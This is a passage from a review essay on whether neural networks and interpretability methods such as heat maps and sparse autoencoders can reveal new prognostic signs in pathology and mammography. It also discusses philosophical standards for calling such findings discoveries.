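| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

There is no sign of extra risk until TAF is widespread, which looks more like a threshold than the quantity-dependent association L'Imperio and colleagues describe. However, the groups with less TAF are small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in them. Widespread TAF was still associated with cancer death after further adjustment for age, sex, grade and several other features, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The team decided on this analysis after seeing pilot data from 200 cases, and the paper does not state whether those cases are among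 the 258. Google also helped to design the study and analyse the data.

Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, used the Graz archive to train a model that predicts whether a tumour has spread to the lymph nodes. The model did suspiciously well in early tests because staff had scanned most stage II slides before the stage III slides, and it had learned to tell earlier scans from later ones. The team checked the scanner settings and looked at the slides but never found out what had changed. They had to discard all development cases scanned before a certain date.

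The survival network was trained on the same archive, and stage III patients die of their cancer more often, so it may have learned the same shortcut. That shortcut could not easily explain why the network also predicted survival within each stage, and it cannot explain the result in Monza, where the pathologists used no scanner.

### Fat, inflammation and lymph nodes

Krogue and colleagues also found a cluster that resembles TAF. It consisted mostly of fat and inflammatory cells, with only occasional tumour cells, and of the five clusters in their model it was the most strongly associated with spread to the lymph nodes. Brockmoeller and colleagues had already reported "inflamed fat" as a sign of lymph node spread in T1 and T2 tumours, which have not grown through the muscle. Krogue's team studied T3 and T4 tumours and argues that, together, the two results show that the feature reflects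 more than how deeply the tumour has grown.

The support is weaker than it first looks. After adjustment for known features and the other clusters, the fat-and-inflammation cluster was significant in later patients from Graz (odds ratio 1.88). In comparable patients from Stanford it was not significant (odds ratio 1.31, confidence interval 0.47 to 3.64), but two other clusters were, and neither was mainly fat.

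### Pathologists describe nearly the same thing

Wulczyn and colleagues published their paper in April 2021, and in September pathologists at the University of Augsburg in Germany described a similar feature that they had found with a microscope. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, introduced it as a new biomarker for colon cancer. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at one or more places along its advancing edge, a gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. According to Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024), in *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, pathologists needed an average of 21.6 seconds to check a slide.

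The two teams later compared their features. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, reviewed the patches that Wulczyn's team had published. Of 175 TAF patches, 117 (66.9%) met the definition of SARIFA, including all 25 patches closest to the centre of the cluster. Most of the others had some tissue or inflammation between the tumour and the fat. A few contained mucus, or inflammatory cells and nerve tissue that resembled cancer cells.

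None of 125 patches from outside the TAF cluster met the definition. Reitsam and colleagues take this as further evidence of overlap, but most patches of a tumour probably contain little fat, so few would have qualified anyway. A stricter test would start with areas pathologists had marked as SARIFA and count how many the software assigns to the TAF cluster.

Reitsam's team concludes that direct contact with fat may be the part of TAF that matters. Among 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection, the team found 45 with TAF but no direct contact. Patients with these tumours had somewhat shorter overall survival than the other 93, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). The conclusion is plausible, but the groups were small, so TAF without direct contact could still have a moderate effect.

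### What the meta-analysis pools

Evidence on SARIFA has grown much faster than evidence on TAF. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (July 2026) combined the studies of SARIFA in colorectal cancer in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Compared with SARIFA-negative patients, SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01), based on 5,932 patients in seven groups. For death from any cause it was 1.53, based on 4,545 patients. If 20% of SARIFA-negative patients died of their cancer within five years, a hazard ratio of 1.77 would mean that about 33% of otherwise similar SARIFA-positive patients did too (present author's calculation).

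The results were consistent across the groups, and all were adjusted for other risk factors such as stage. Pathologists agree well on SARIFA, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.92. But all the studies were retrospective, so the researchers scored old slides from patients who had not received standardized treatment. There were too few studies to test for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

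Nic Reitsam and Bruno Märkl, two of the meta-analysis's four authors, belong to the group that introduced SARIFA. At least one of them is also an author of at least four of the six pooled studies. Märkl was senior author of the first SARIFA paper on colon cancer, and Reitsam was first or joint first author of three others. This makes work led by others more valuable, though it does not make the result wrong. In *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival* (2025), Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues scored 1,876 patients in two Finnish groups and found hazard ratios for cancer death of 1.75 and 2.09. The first is almost the same as the pooled estimate of 1.77, and the second is higher.

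A second meta-analysis, *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes* (Lao, Tian and Guan, 2026), came from a hospital in Shenyang, China. It found a hazard ratio of 1.48 for death from any cause in colorectal cancer, close to the 1.53 in the first. The similar results show that the calculation does not depend on who does it, but they add little independent evidence about patients because both meta-analyses use mostly the same studies.

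Depth of invasion is a concern for SARIFA as well, since at most 6% of T1 and T2 tumours are positive, compared with about 29% of all tumours. *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (Foersch, Harb and colleagues, 2025) therefore included only T3 and T4 tumours, and SARIFA still predicted worse survival. A large Dutch study found the same within T3 and within T4 separately. As with TAF, differences in depth among T3 tumours could account for some of this association. A better check would be to adjust for how many millimetres each tumour has grown beyond the muscle.

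The meta-analysis tests SARIFA, a yes-or-no feature that pathologists defined, so it gives no direct evidence about TAF. A tumour can have plenty of TAF without being SARIFA-positive. The evidence from outside Graz for TAF as Wulczyn's team found it comes mainly from the 258 patients in Monza. The TCGA data add less evidence than they seem to, because Reitsam's team counted every SARIFA-positive tumour there as having TAF without checking separately. The SARIFA results can fairly be taken to support the part of TAF in which tumour and fat touch, but not TAF as a whole.

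### Do tumours feed on fat?

The Augsburg group proposes that tumour cells take up fatty acids from the fat cells they touch and use them as fuel, and that a weak immune response helps the tumour cells reach the fat. If so, contact with fat would be a cause of aggressive growth and not only a sign of it.

For colorectal cancer, the evidence on fat comes largely from gene activity in TCGA samples. *Novel biomarker SARIFA in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Grozdanov and colleagues, 2023) compared 69 SARIFA-positive tumours with 138 SARIFA-negative ones and found differences in the activity of genes involved in fat metabolism. The later comparison with TAF found higher activity of *CD36*, whose protein brings fatty acids into cells, and *FABP4*, whose protein carries them inside the cell.

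A simple alternative explanation is that the extra activity comes from fat cells rather than tumour cells. The measurements come from whole pieces of tissue, and fat cells make large amounts of both proteins. A sample in which tumour touches fat is likely to contain more fat cells, so both genes would appear more active even if the tumour cells had not changed. Another gene on the list, *ADIPOQ*, supports this explanation because it is active almost only in fat cells.

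Better evidence comes from stomach cancer, where Märkl and colleagues report that measurements at specific places in the tissue showed more FABP4 in the tumour cells of SARIFA-positive cases. In one stomach tumour, a stain for fat coloured the tumour cells near fat tissue but not those in the tumour's centre. Laboratory studies of ovarian cancer went further and blocked FABP4, which reduced the amount of tumour. It is not yet known whether colon tumours behave the same way, but similar location-specific measurements could answer that.

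The evidence for immune changes also consists only of associations. In the Finnish patients, SARIFA-positive tumours contained fewer T cells and more of the macrophages thought to help tumours grow. In a group of 45 patients, those with positive tumours had fewer natural killer cells in their blood. However, the definition of SARIFA excludes places where inflammation separates tumour from fat, so it partly selects for a weak immune response. The blood result avoids this problem but comes from very few patients. A small study also found fewer regulatory T cells in positive tumours, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of weaker immunity because these cells normally hold the immune response back.

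Researchers have examined two simpler explanations, obesity and genetic mutations. Wulczyn and colleagues suggested obesity as a possible reason for TAF, but the Augsburg group found no association between SARIFA and body mass index. The same group at first found no link between SARIFA and known high-risk mutations in the TCGA tumours. The larger Dutch study later found *BRAF* mutations in 23% of SARIFA-positive tumours and 14% of negative ones, so genetics may play some part.

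Uncertainty about the biology does not undermine the association with survival. A feature can be prognostic, meaning it helps forecast the course of the disease, even if nobody knows why.

### Who found it?

Wulczyn and Liu describe the work as the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The claim that experts can learn from a model is well supported, because the Monza pathologists studied patches that a model had singled out and then found the same feature in other patients, with moderate success in predicting survival.

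It is less clear whether the feature was new. Pathologists have long known that tumours grow into fat, since the T category depends on it. The review *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes earlier work by Kather and colleagues that linked the presence of fat tissue on slides to poor survival. Kather's group published this work in 2019, using a network trained to recognise nine types of tissue that people had chosen. Their finding concerned fat in general, and the specific claim that tumour cells close to fat indicate a worse prognosis, even among tumours of the same T category, seems to have first appeared in the 2021 papers.

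The Augsburg pathologists almost certainly did not get the idea from Google's network, because five months would have been very little time to plan, carry out and publish their first study, which covered 449 patients. It is therefore reasonable to credit the network-based work with finding the feature first, and equally reasonable to credit the pathologists with finding it independently. Their version is also more precise, easier to apply and better tested. This case shows that a network can lead people to a real feature, but it is a poor example of a network finding something that people could not have found without one.

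The independent discovery is more valuable as evidence that the feature is real. The Augsburg study used different patients, different slides and no network, so a quirk of the Graz scanners or the clustering software can't explain both results. The agreement doesn't rule out a problem common to both studies, such as differences in treatment or depth of invasion.

Later evidence from other networks also points to fat. Märkl and colleagues cite a model by Foersch and colleagues whose heat maps marked fat cells close to the tumour. These were Guided Grad-CAM maps, which hardly changed when Adebayo's team randomized a network's weights, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, provide a better test with a different survival network. Among 349 patients, SARIFA-positive tumours had 8.44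 times the odds of a high-risk score, after adjustment for depth and lymph node status. Yet these three features together explained only 29.6% of the variance in the scores, so the network responds mostly to other features. In at least one other model, by Tsai and colleagues, the stroma and its connective-tissue cells appeared to matter most.

It is also unclear how much the survival network contributed to finding TAF. The clusters came from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so the team could have compared each cluster directly with the patients' survival, without the survival network. Krogue and colleagues did something very similar for lymph nodes. They chose clusters by how well they predicted spread, without training a network for that task, and still found a cluster dominated by fat. Ranking the 200 clusters by their association with survival in the Graz training cases would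 show whether TAF ranks first without the survival network.

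## Mammograms: testing an explanation by building a model from it

In colon cancer, the share of tumour patches next to fat predicted survival nearly as well as the network that had led researchers to this feature. A group at Duke University designed a study around this kind of test. They suspected that a network for predicting breast cancer relies heavily on differences between the left and right breast, so they built a second network that can use only those differences and compared the two networks.

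The original network, Mirai, estimates a patient's risk of developing breast cancer within one to five years. Its input is a standard screening mammogram, which consists of four X-rays, two of each breast from different angles. Its developers trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to the review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*. They later tested it on 62,185 patients from seven hospitals in five countries, according to *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk*. Mirai outperforms standard risk calculators, but *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* calls it largely a black box and says it is unclear why it performs well.

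### Two copies of the same breast

The idea came from a workaround that Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) describe in *AsymMirai*. They wanted to run Mirai on public collections that contained images of only one breast. Mirai requires images of both breasts, so they used a mirror image in place of the missing one, and every risk score came out low. When they then mirrored the images in complete examinations, Mirai again consistently predicted low risk, even for patients with lesions that needed follow-up.

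This is an experiment on Mirai itself, like swapping the tokens between X-rays in the COVID-19 study. It is good evidence that Mirai's high scores depend on a difference between the two sides. But mirroring removes every difference at once, including those in density, shape, positioning and lesions, so it does not show which of them matters. Perfectly symmetrical breasts are also unlike anything in the training data, and networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images.

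### How AsymMirai compares the two sides

AsymMirai keeps Mirai's first stage, a ResNet-18 network that turns each X-ray into a stack of feature maps. Mirai's next stage is a transformer that combines the four images in ways that are hard to follow. AsymMirai replaces it with a simple comparison, which a later model, *VMRA-MaR* (2025), also adopts and writes as a formula. Let $L_c$ be the $c$-th feature map of the left breast and $R^F_c$ the matching map of the right breast, flipped so that corresponding places line up. The difference at row $h$ and column $w$ is:

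$$D(h,w) = \sqrt{\sum_{c} \big(L_c(h,w) - R^F_c(h,w)\big)^2}$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with values of 4 and 1 at some place in the left breast and 1 and 5 at the same place in the right. The differences are 3 and −4, so $D$ is 5. AsymMirai takes the largest $D$ for each of the two angles and averages the two values to get the risk score. A box covering 1/25 of the image marks the place where $D$ was largest.

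Cynthia Rudin, one of the study's two senior authors, has long argued for building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. In AsymMirai, the heat map is a step in the calculation, so nobody has to test whether it reflects the model. The map helped the team find the cause of several false alarms, including a badly positioned breast and an implant that was missing from one of the views. But the values AsymMirai compares still come from a network with millions of weights, and the map shows only where the breasts differ most, not how they differ.

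### Accuracy with and without the rest of Mirai

Donnelly and colleagues trained AsymMirai on mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta and compared it with Mirai on 16,314 other patients from the same collection. The number of patients with enough follow-up fell for longer-term predictions, to 5,419 at five years. The table gives the AUCs.

| Prediction | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
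| 2 years | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 years | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 3 years, white patients | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 3 years, Black patients | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 3 years, under 50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 3 years, 50 to 70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 years, over 70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

AsymMirai keeps between 76% and 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing (present author's calculation). Mirai was still significantly better at every horizon in a paired test. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but this is weak evidence against a difference because both models scored the same patients. The one-year figures are hard to interpret because some of those cancers may already have been present.

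Both models did worse for Black patients. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared first stage, because only 3.75% of Mirai's training data came from Black patients. In patients under 50, comparing the two breasts gave nearly the same AUC as the full Mirai model. But that group had few cancers, so the study cannot show whether asymmetry matters more at younger ages.

This is a sufficiency test, which shows whether a feature is enough for a model to predict well. Passing it does not show that the original model uses the feature, since two models can be about equally accurate for different reasons. The scores of AsymMirai and Mirai had a correlation of about 0.7, so they shared only about half their variance. The evidence that Mirai itself uses asymmetry comes from the mirrored mammograms, and Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that Mirai does not use only asymmetry.

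The study also didn't test AsymMirai against a model that takes the strongest response in either breast without comparing the two. Such a model might do nearly as well, because Mirai's first stage has already learned to respond to tissue associated with cancer, so a suspicious spot in one breast will produce a large difference from the other. If it did, AsymMirai's AUCs would be mostly due to the first stage.

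The study's most striking result is a three-year AUC of 0.92 in 183 patients for whom AsymMirai marked nearly the same place in successive examinations. This result rests on very few cancers, since only five of all 549 patients with such stable marks developed cancer. Donnelly and colleagues describe the group as very low-risk, comparing its cancer rate of 0.9% with 2.6% in the full Emory collection. But the rate among the 16,314 patients in their own analysis was 1.4%. At that rate, about eight of the 549 would have developed cancer, and chance could easily explain the difference between eight and five (present author's calculations). *VMRA-MaR*, by contrast, raises the risk score when the marked place stays the same.

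### What radiologists already knew about asymmetry

Radiologists routinely compare the two breasts, and "asymmetry" is a term in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for their reports. *STA-Risk* (2025) states that doctors already recognised asymmetry as a marker of future risk, because subtle differences often appear before a visible lesion. By 2013, researchers had predicted near-term risk from hand-designed measures of asymmetry.

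AsymMirai's contribution is therefore to show how much of a leading model's accuracy can come from a known kind of sign. Its measure is related to BI-RADS asymmetry but not equivalent to it. The measure is not yet a named feature, because computing it requires Mirai's first stage.

The study also does not explain why asymmetry precedes cancer. The difference could be a tumour too small to recognise, a change in the tissue that makes a tumour more likely, or dense tissue that hides one. Checking where the cancers later appeared would help to distinguish these explanations. Of the five patients with stable marks who developed cancer, four had marks on or next to the later tumour. Checking all 236 patients in the comparison who developed cancer would show whether AsymMirai usually marks the place where the tumour later appears or only identifies which patients are at risk.

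### Splitting an embedding into thousands of features

AsymMirai tests one hypothesis about a network, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of candidate features without anyone having to propose them. A single number in an embedding often responds to several unrelated things, so the SAE rewrites the embedding as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero. Researchers hope each nonzero number will stand for one recognisable thing. Unlike clustering, which puts each patch of an image in a single group, an SAE can find several features in the same patch.

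Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, applied one to Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms and their written reports. The SAE turns each embedding $x$ of 2,048 numbers into a list $z$ of 16,384 features, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from that list. Training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\, z - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x)$$

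The SAE learns the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalizes the summed sizes of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Some newer versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest features.

To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the images in which it is strongest. They can also set it to zero, rebuild the embedding and check whether the prediction changes. This deletion test inside the network can show that a prediction depends on a feature, but a suppressor, like skull size in the hippocampus example, would also pass it.

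### Mostly familiar signs

Nakka found that keeping only ten features nearly restored Mammo-CLIP's original AUC in several cases, while switching off more than ten of the top features lowered it sharply. Some of these features responded to calcium deposits or masses, and others to the background. Overlap with radiologists' boxes was low for both calcium and mass features, averaging 0.11 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 (present author's calculation). The mass features therefore aligned better, although Nakka describes them as poorly aligned and the calcium features as well aligned. One background feature was active in all images, which Nakka takes as evidence that the network relies on it. But a feature can be active without affecting the output, and the experiments switched features off only in groups.

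Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used ten features to recover up to 87.8% of a network's performance on CT and MRI scans (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*). For chest X-rays, *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) shows features for brain stimulators, orthopaedic screws, piercings, bowel obstruction and films with inverted colours. These features help find shortcuts, but none is a new sign of disease. One feature represents X-rays of women without any disease, so an SAE can combine properties that people would separate.

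Researchers have used SAEs most in pathology. In an early attempt, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) found features linked to cell and tissue types. In a blinded test described in *Histoscope*, pathologists judged that 82% of the features they were shown each stood for a single concept.

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model uses such features. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, from pattern 3 to the most aggressive, pattern 5. The team trained an SAE with 2,048 features and used pathologists' annotations to match 69 of them to known arrangements. Without retraining, these features detected cribriform glands, which look like sieves, with an AUC of 0.849 in biopsies from another hospital. Switching off the features for a pattern removed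 between 49% and 98% of the grading network's predictions of that pattern. Doing so always had a larger effect than switching off any of 20 random sets of equally active features.

The team matched these features to known patterns, so none of them could be a new sign. Any unknown sign would be among the other 1,979 features, which are harder to interpret. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can find different features, so a candidate sign should at least reappear when researchers retrain the SAE.

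*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of interpreting features by starting with named ones. Like an SAE, the method describes each slide with a small number of features, but it chooses them from a list of 989 terms that pathologists use. The team tested it on seven tasks where pathologists already know the answer. On a scale where 1 means a complete and correct description, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.09 for random terms. The team has since published candidate signs for 26 molecular tasks, for experts to check. Given the score on known signs, many of these candidates are probably wrong or incomplete. The method can find a new link between a familiar sign and a mutation, but it can't find a sign that has no name yet.

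### An unexpected link and a claimed discovery

None of this work has produced a feature that was both new and confirmed on independent patients. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested SAEs on everyday photographs and images of animals, and states that it validates a tool and does not deliver new discoveries. Two studies of cancer slides came closer to producing such a feature.

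*Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* (Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues, 2026) studied 720 patients with an aggressive brain tumour at three German hospitals. The team's network separated patients who died within 180 days from those who lived at least 360 days with an AUC of 0.67. The team then used an SAE to describe the tissue that the network associated with each group. Dead tissue and bleeding were associated with shorter survival, as doctors would expect. Densely packed tumour was associated with longer survival, which is surprising because dense growth is a bad sign in many cancers.

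The extent of surgery may explain the link between dense tumour and longer survival. Patients tend to live longer when surgeons remove more of the tumour, and slides from these patients may also contain more dense tumour. The survival analysis adjusted for age, sex and a molecular marker, but not for the extent of surgery. The features were mostly linked to the same survival group at all three hospitals, but these links are based on the network's scores rather than on how long patients lived, so they do not replicate the finding. At the third hospital the network's AUC was 0.44, no better than guessing. The agreement therefore shows that the network scores tissue consistently, but not whether dense tumour goes with longer survival at that hospital.

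*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a June 2026 preprint by Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, does claim a discovery. They trained an SAE on 120 million patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas and used it to study a model that predicts mutations in *EGFR*, a gene doctors test when choosing drugs for lung cancer. Two of the most influential features showed "hobnail" cells, which bulge into the space inside a gland. Kim and colleagues call these cells a previously unrecognised biomarker of *EGFR* mutations.

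Across 530 patients, the two features had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation, so even the stronger one accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The patients came from the same collection as the SAE's training images, but the SAE used no information about mutations, so this overlap alone would not create the association. A confounder in the collection could create it. For example, *EGFR* mutations are more common in people who have never smoked, and their tumours may look different for reasons other than the mutation.

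The association is probably real, because pathologists had already found it without a network. In 2009, Ninomiya and colleagues reported a link between *EGFR* mutations and hobnail cells in the same type of lung cancer. The SAE seems to have recovered a known sign here too.

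## Competing standards for calling a finding a discovery

Some people would still call the link between hobnail cells and *EGFR* mutations a discovery, because nobody had told the network to look for such cells. Others would first want to know why the cells and the mutation go together. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several standards for such cases, which differ mainly in how well anyone must understand the model and what researchers must show without relying on it.

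### Where a hypothesis comes from

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery (how people arrive at a hypothesis) from the context of justification (how they show that it is true). A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream and still justify it with sound experiments. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. It matters that nobody can follow how a network reached its output if that output is itself the finding, as with a diagnosis, but not if the output only suggests where to look.

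One of Duede's examples is from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric and algebraic properties of knots were connected, but didn't know precisely how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A gradient calculation, much like the one behind the simplest heat maps, identified the three geometric properties that mattered most to the prediction. The mathematicians used these to guess a formula, constructed knots that violated it, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would hold even if the gradients had been misleading.

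Duede's other example, which is closer to medicine, is a network that predicted where aftershocks follow an earthquake. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities, none of them inputs to the network, explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Wulczyn's team similarly explained a network's risk scores by the share of tissue in each cluster.

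Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanation methods add to this kind of exploration because a heat map can draw attention to an unknown pattern and a counterfactual can suggest a cause. Their hypothetical example uses Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. If its predicted risk of diabetes fell only when a patient both lost weight and had no sleep apnoea, researchers could test whether excess weight causes diabetes mainly in people with sleep apnoea. Zednik and Boelsen accept that such inferences are insecure, because the model may be wrong. The inferences also assume that nothing else changes, but generated images often change other features too. In one case, a piece of lung appeared next to a "healthier" vertebra.

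*Put it to the Test* similarly argues that explanation methods can lead to genuine scientific understanding when researchers embed them suitably in their work. The four-phase method for retinal photographs was an attempt to do this.

The argument is weaker for medicine than the knot example suggests. A proof is conclusive however many bad guesses came before it, but a measurement on new patients can come out positive by chance, so the number and quality of the guesses affect how many of the "confirmed" findings are false.

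### How many leads are false

Suppose an explanation method suggests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Researchers test each one on new patients with 80% power, which means that a true hypothesis has an 80% chance of passing. A false one has a 5% chance. On average, 8 true hypotheses pass (80% of 10) and so do 4.5 false ones (5% of 90). The share of false findings among those that pass is

$$\frac{4.5}{8 + 4.5} = 36\%$$

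although every test was sound and used the usual threshold of 0.05.

The share of findings that are false depends heavily on the source of the hypotheses. If a better method yields 30 true hypotheses in 100, 24 true and 3.5 false ones pass, so 13% of the findings are false. If a useless heat map yields only one true hypothesis in 100, 86% of the findings are false. Sparse autoencoders make the problem worse because they produce so many candidates. If someone tested all 16,384 features of the mammogram autoencoder against an outcome unrelated to any of them, about 800 would pass.

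Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests gives a stricter threshold of 0.0005, which almost eliminates false findings. With the same number of patients, though, the power falls from 80% to about 25%, so only two or three of the ten true hypotheses pass. It works better to take the 12.5 hypotheses that pass at 0.05 and retest them on a second group of patients. About 6.4 true hypotheses and 0.2 false ones pass both tests.

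But retesting removes only errors due to chance. Suppose 10 of the 90 false hypotheses concern features that do differ between the groups, but only because of a confounder such as age. These hypotheses pass each test as often as the true ones do, so 6.4 of them also remain after two rounds, and about half of the confirmed findings are wrong. Removing these errors requires changing the comparison, for example by matching patients for age.

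Duede's conclusion therefore needs qualifying. An unreliable map does not make a well-tested finding less true, but researchers who use one need more and better tests, and readers cannot judge the result without knowing how many hypotheses the team tried.

### Evidence from outside the model

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, attributes the problem to "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and also denies that opacity is the main obstacle.

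Sullivan explains the idea with a simple model by Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coins lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they have segregated any real one. Knowing exactly how each coin moved would not help establish that, because it requires evidence about why people move house, and researchers gathered some of that evidence only years later.

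Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- A network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs has a strong link, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer.
- Deep Patient has a weaker one. It did surprisingly badly at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that for other diseases it relied partly on a doctor's decision to order a test.
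- The weakest link belongs to a network that predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.91 for men. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both sexual orientation and the face, but the network also responded to grooming and to the way people pose for such pictures.

The melanoma example shows a gap in the argument. It is well established that cancerous moles look different, but the network could be responding to a ruler that dermatologists place next to suspicious moles. The argument needs evidence that the network relies on a particular feature and that this feature is linked to the disease, and background knowledge supports only the second. Sullivan does require some knowledge of what a network relies on and considers heat maps good enough to provide it, but the tests on chest X-rays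 give reason to doubt that they are.

Zednik and Boelsen reply that link uncertainty is a kind of opacity, because it comes from not knowing which pattern the model has learned, and that explanation methods can reduce it. They are right about the link from network to feature, but no explanation of a network can establish the link from feature to disease, which requires measurements on patients.

A new sign can meet Sullivan's standard even though no background knowledge supports it at first, because Sullivan asks for evidence, which researchers can gather afterwards. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) challenges the comparison with Schelling's board and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining them. The objection has some merit, because a network learns from real patients, whereas Schelling invented the rule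 his coins follow. However, the pneumonia network also learned from real patients, and much of what it learned was which hospital they came from.

How much the first link matters depends on the claim. If researchers measure a feature directly and find that it differs between sick and healthy people, the finding holds whether or not the network used that feature. But if the network's output is part of the evidence, as in the knee-pain study, the researchers need to establish both links.

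### Estimating something about patients

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) start by asking what quantity in the world an explanation method estimates. They distinguish auditing a model to find out how it behaves from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the world. An auditor can feed the model impossible inputs, such as an X-ray with a grey square on it. Scientific inference requires realistic inputs, because a model's response to an X-ray that no patient could have may reveal nothing about patients.

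Their example is a fictional researcher, Laura, who wants to know how pupils' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. Laura trains a network to predict the mathematics grade, $Y$, from everything recorded about a pupil, $X$. None of its weights means anything alone. But if $m$ is the best possible predictor of the average grade and $X_p$ is the Portuguese grade, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X_p = x\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,m(X) \mid X_p = x\,]$$

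The left side is the actual average mathematics grade of pupils with Portuguese grade $x$. The right side is the average of the model's predictions for the same pupils. Laura can therefore use a good network to estimate the actual average, and then calculate the margin of error. In this example, the estimate is reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20) and poor outside that range, where there are few pupils.

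Most heat maps do not meet this standard, because nobody has specified what fact about patients the maps estimate. In the hippocampus example, a map that marks the skull is correct as an audit of the model but wrong as an inference about Alzheimer's disease.

Images are hard to fit into this scheme. Laura's network has the Portuguese grade as an input, but a retinal network has only pixels, and no single pixel gives the number of vessel branches. Freiesleben and colleagues list this as an open problem. Once someone can count the branches, the network is hardly necessary, because they can compare the counts in men and women directly. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to compute the quantity.

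The approach is more useful when nobody can name the feature. Pierson's team, for example, estimated how much of the racial gap in knee pain remains among patients whose X-rays predict the same pain. That quantity is a definite fact about these X-rays, and a better network would estimate it more accurately. But the best possible predictor uses everything in the X-ray that is related to pain, including signs of the patient's race and hospital. A more accurate estimate therefore would not show how much of the gap comes from damage in the knee.

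### Whether an association is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues stress that a network trained on labelled examples represents only associations. Laura's network, for example, cannot show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a pupil's mathematics. An association can support a causal conclusion if researchers have measured and adjusted for the right common causes, but hospital archives seldom record all of them.

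Requiring a mechanism for every discovery would be too strict. Contact between tumour and fat helps to predict survival in colon cancer, although nobody has established how it affects the tumour. But it would be too lenient to accept any association that replicates. The association between eyeliner and low haemoglobin might well replicate in other clinics, but researchers would learn nothing about the blood from it. They could test it without knowing a mechanism, by comparing women of the same age with and without eyeliner, and the association would probably disappear.

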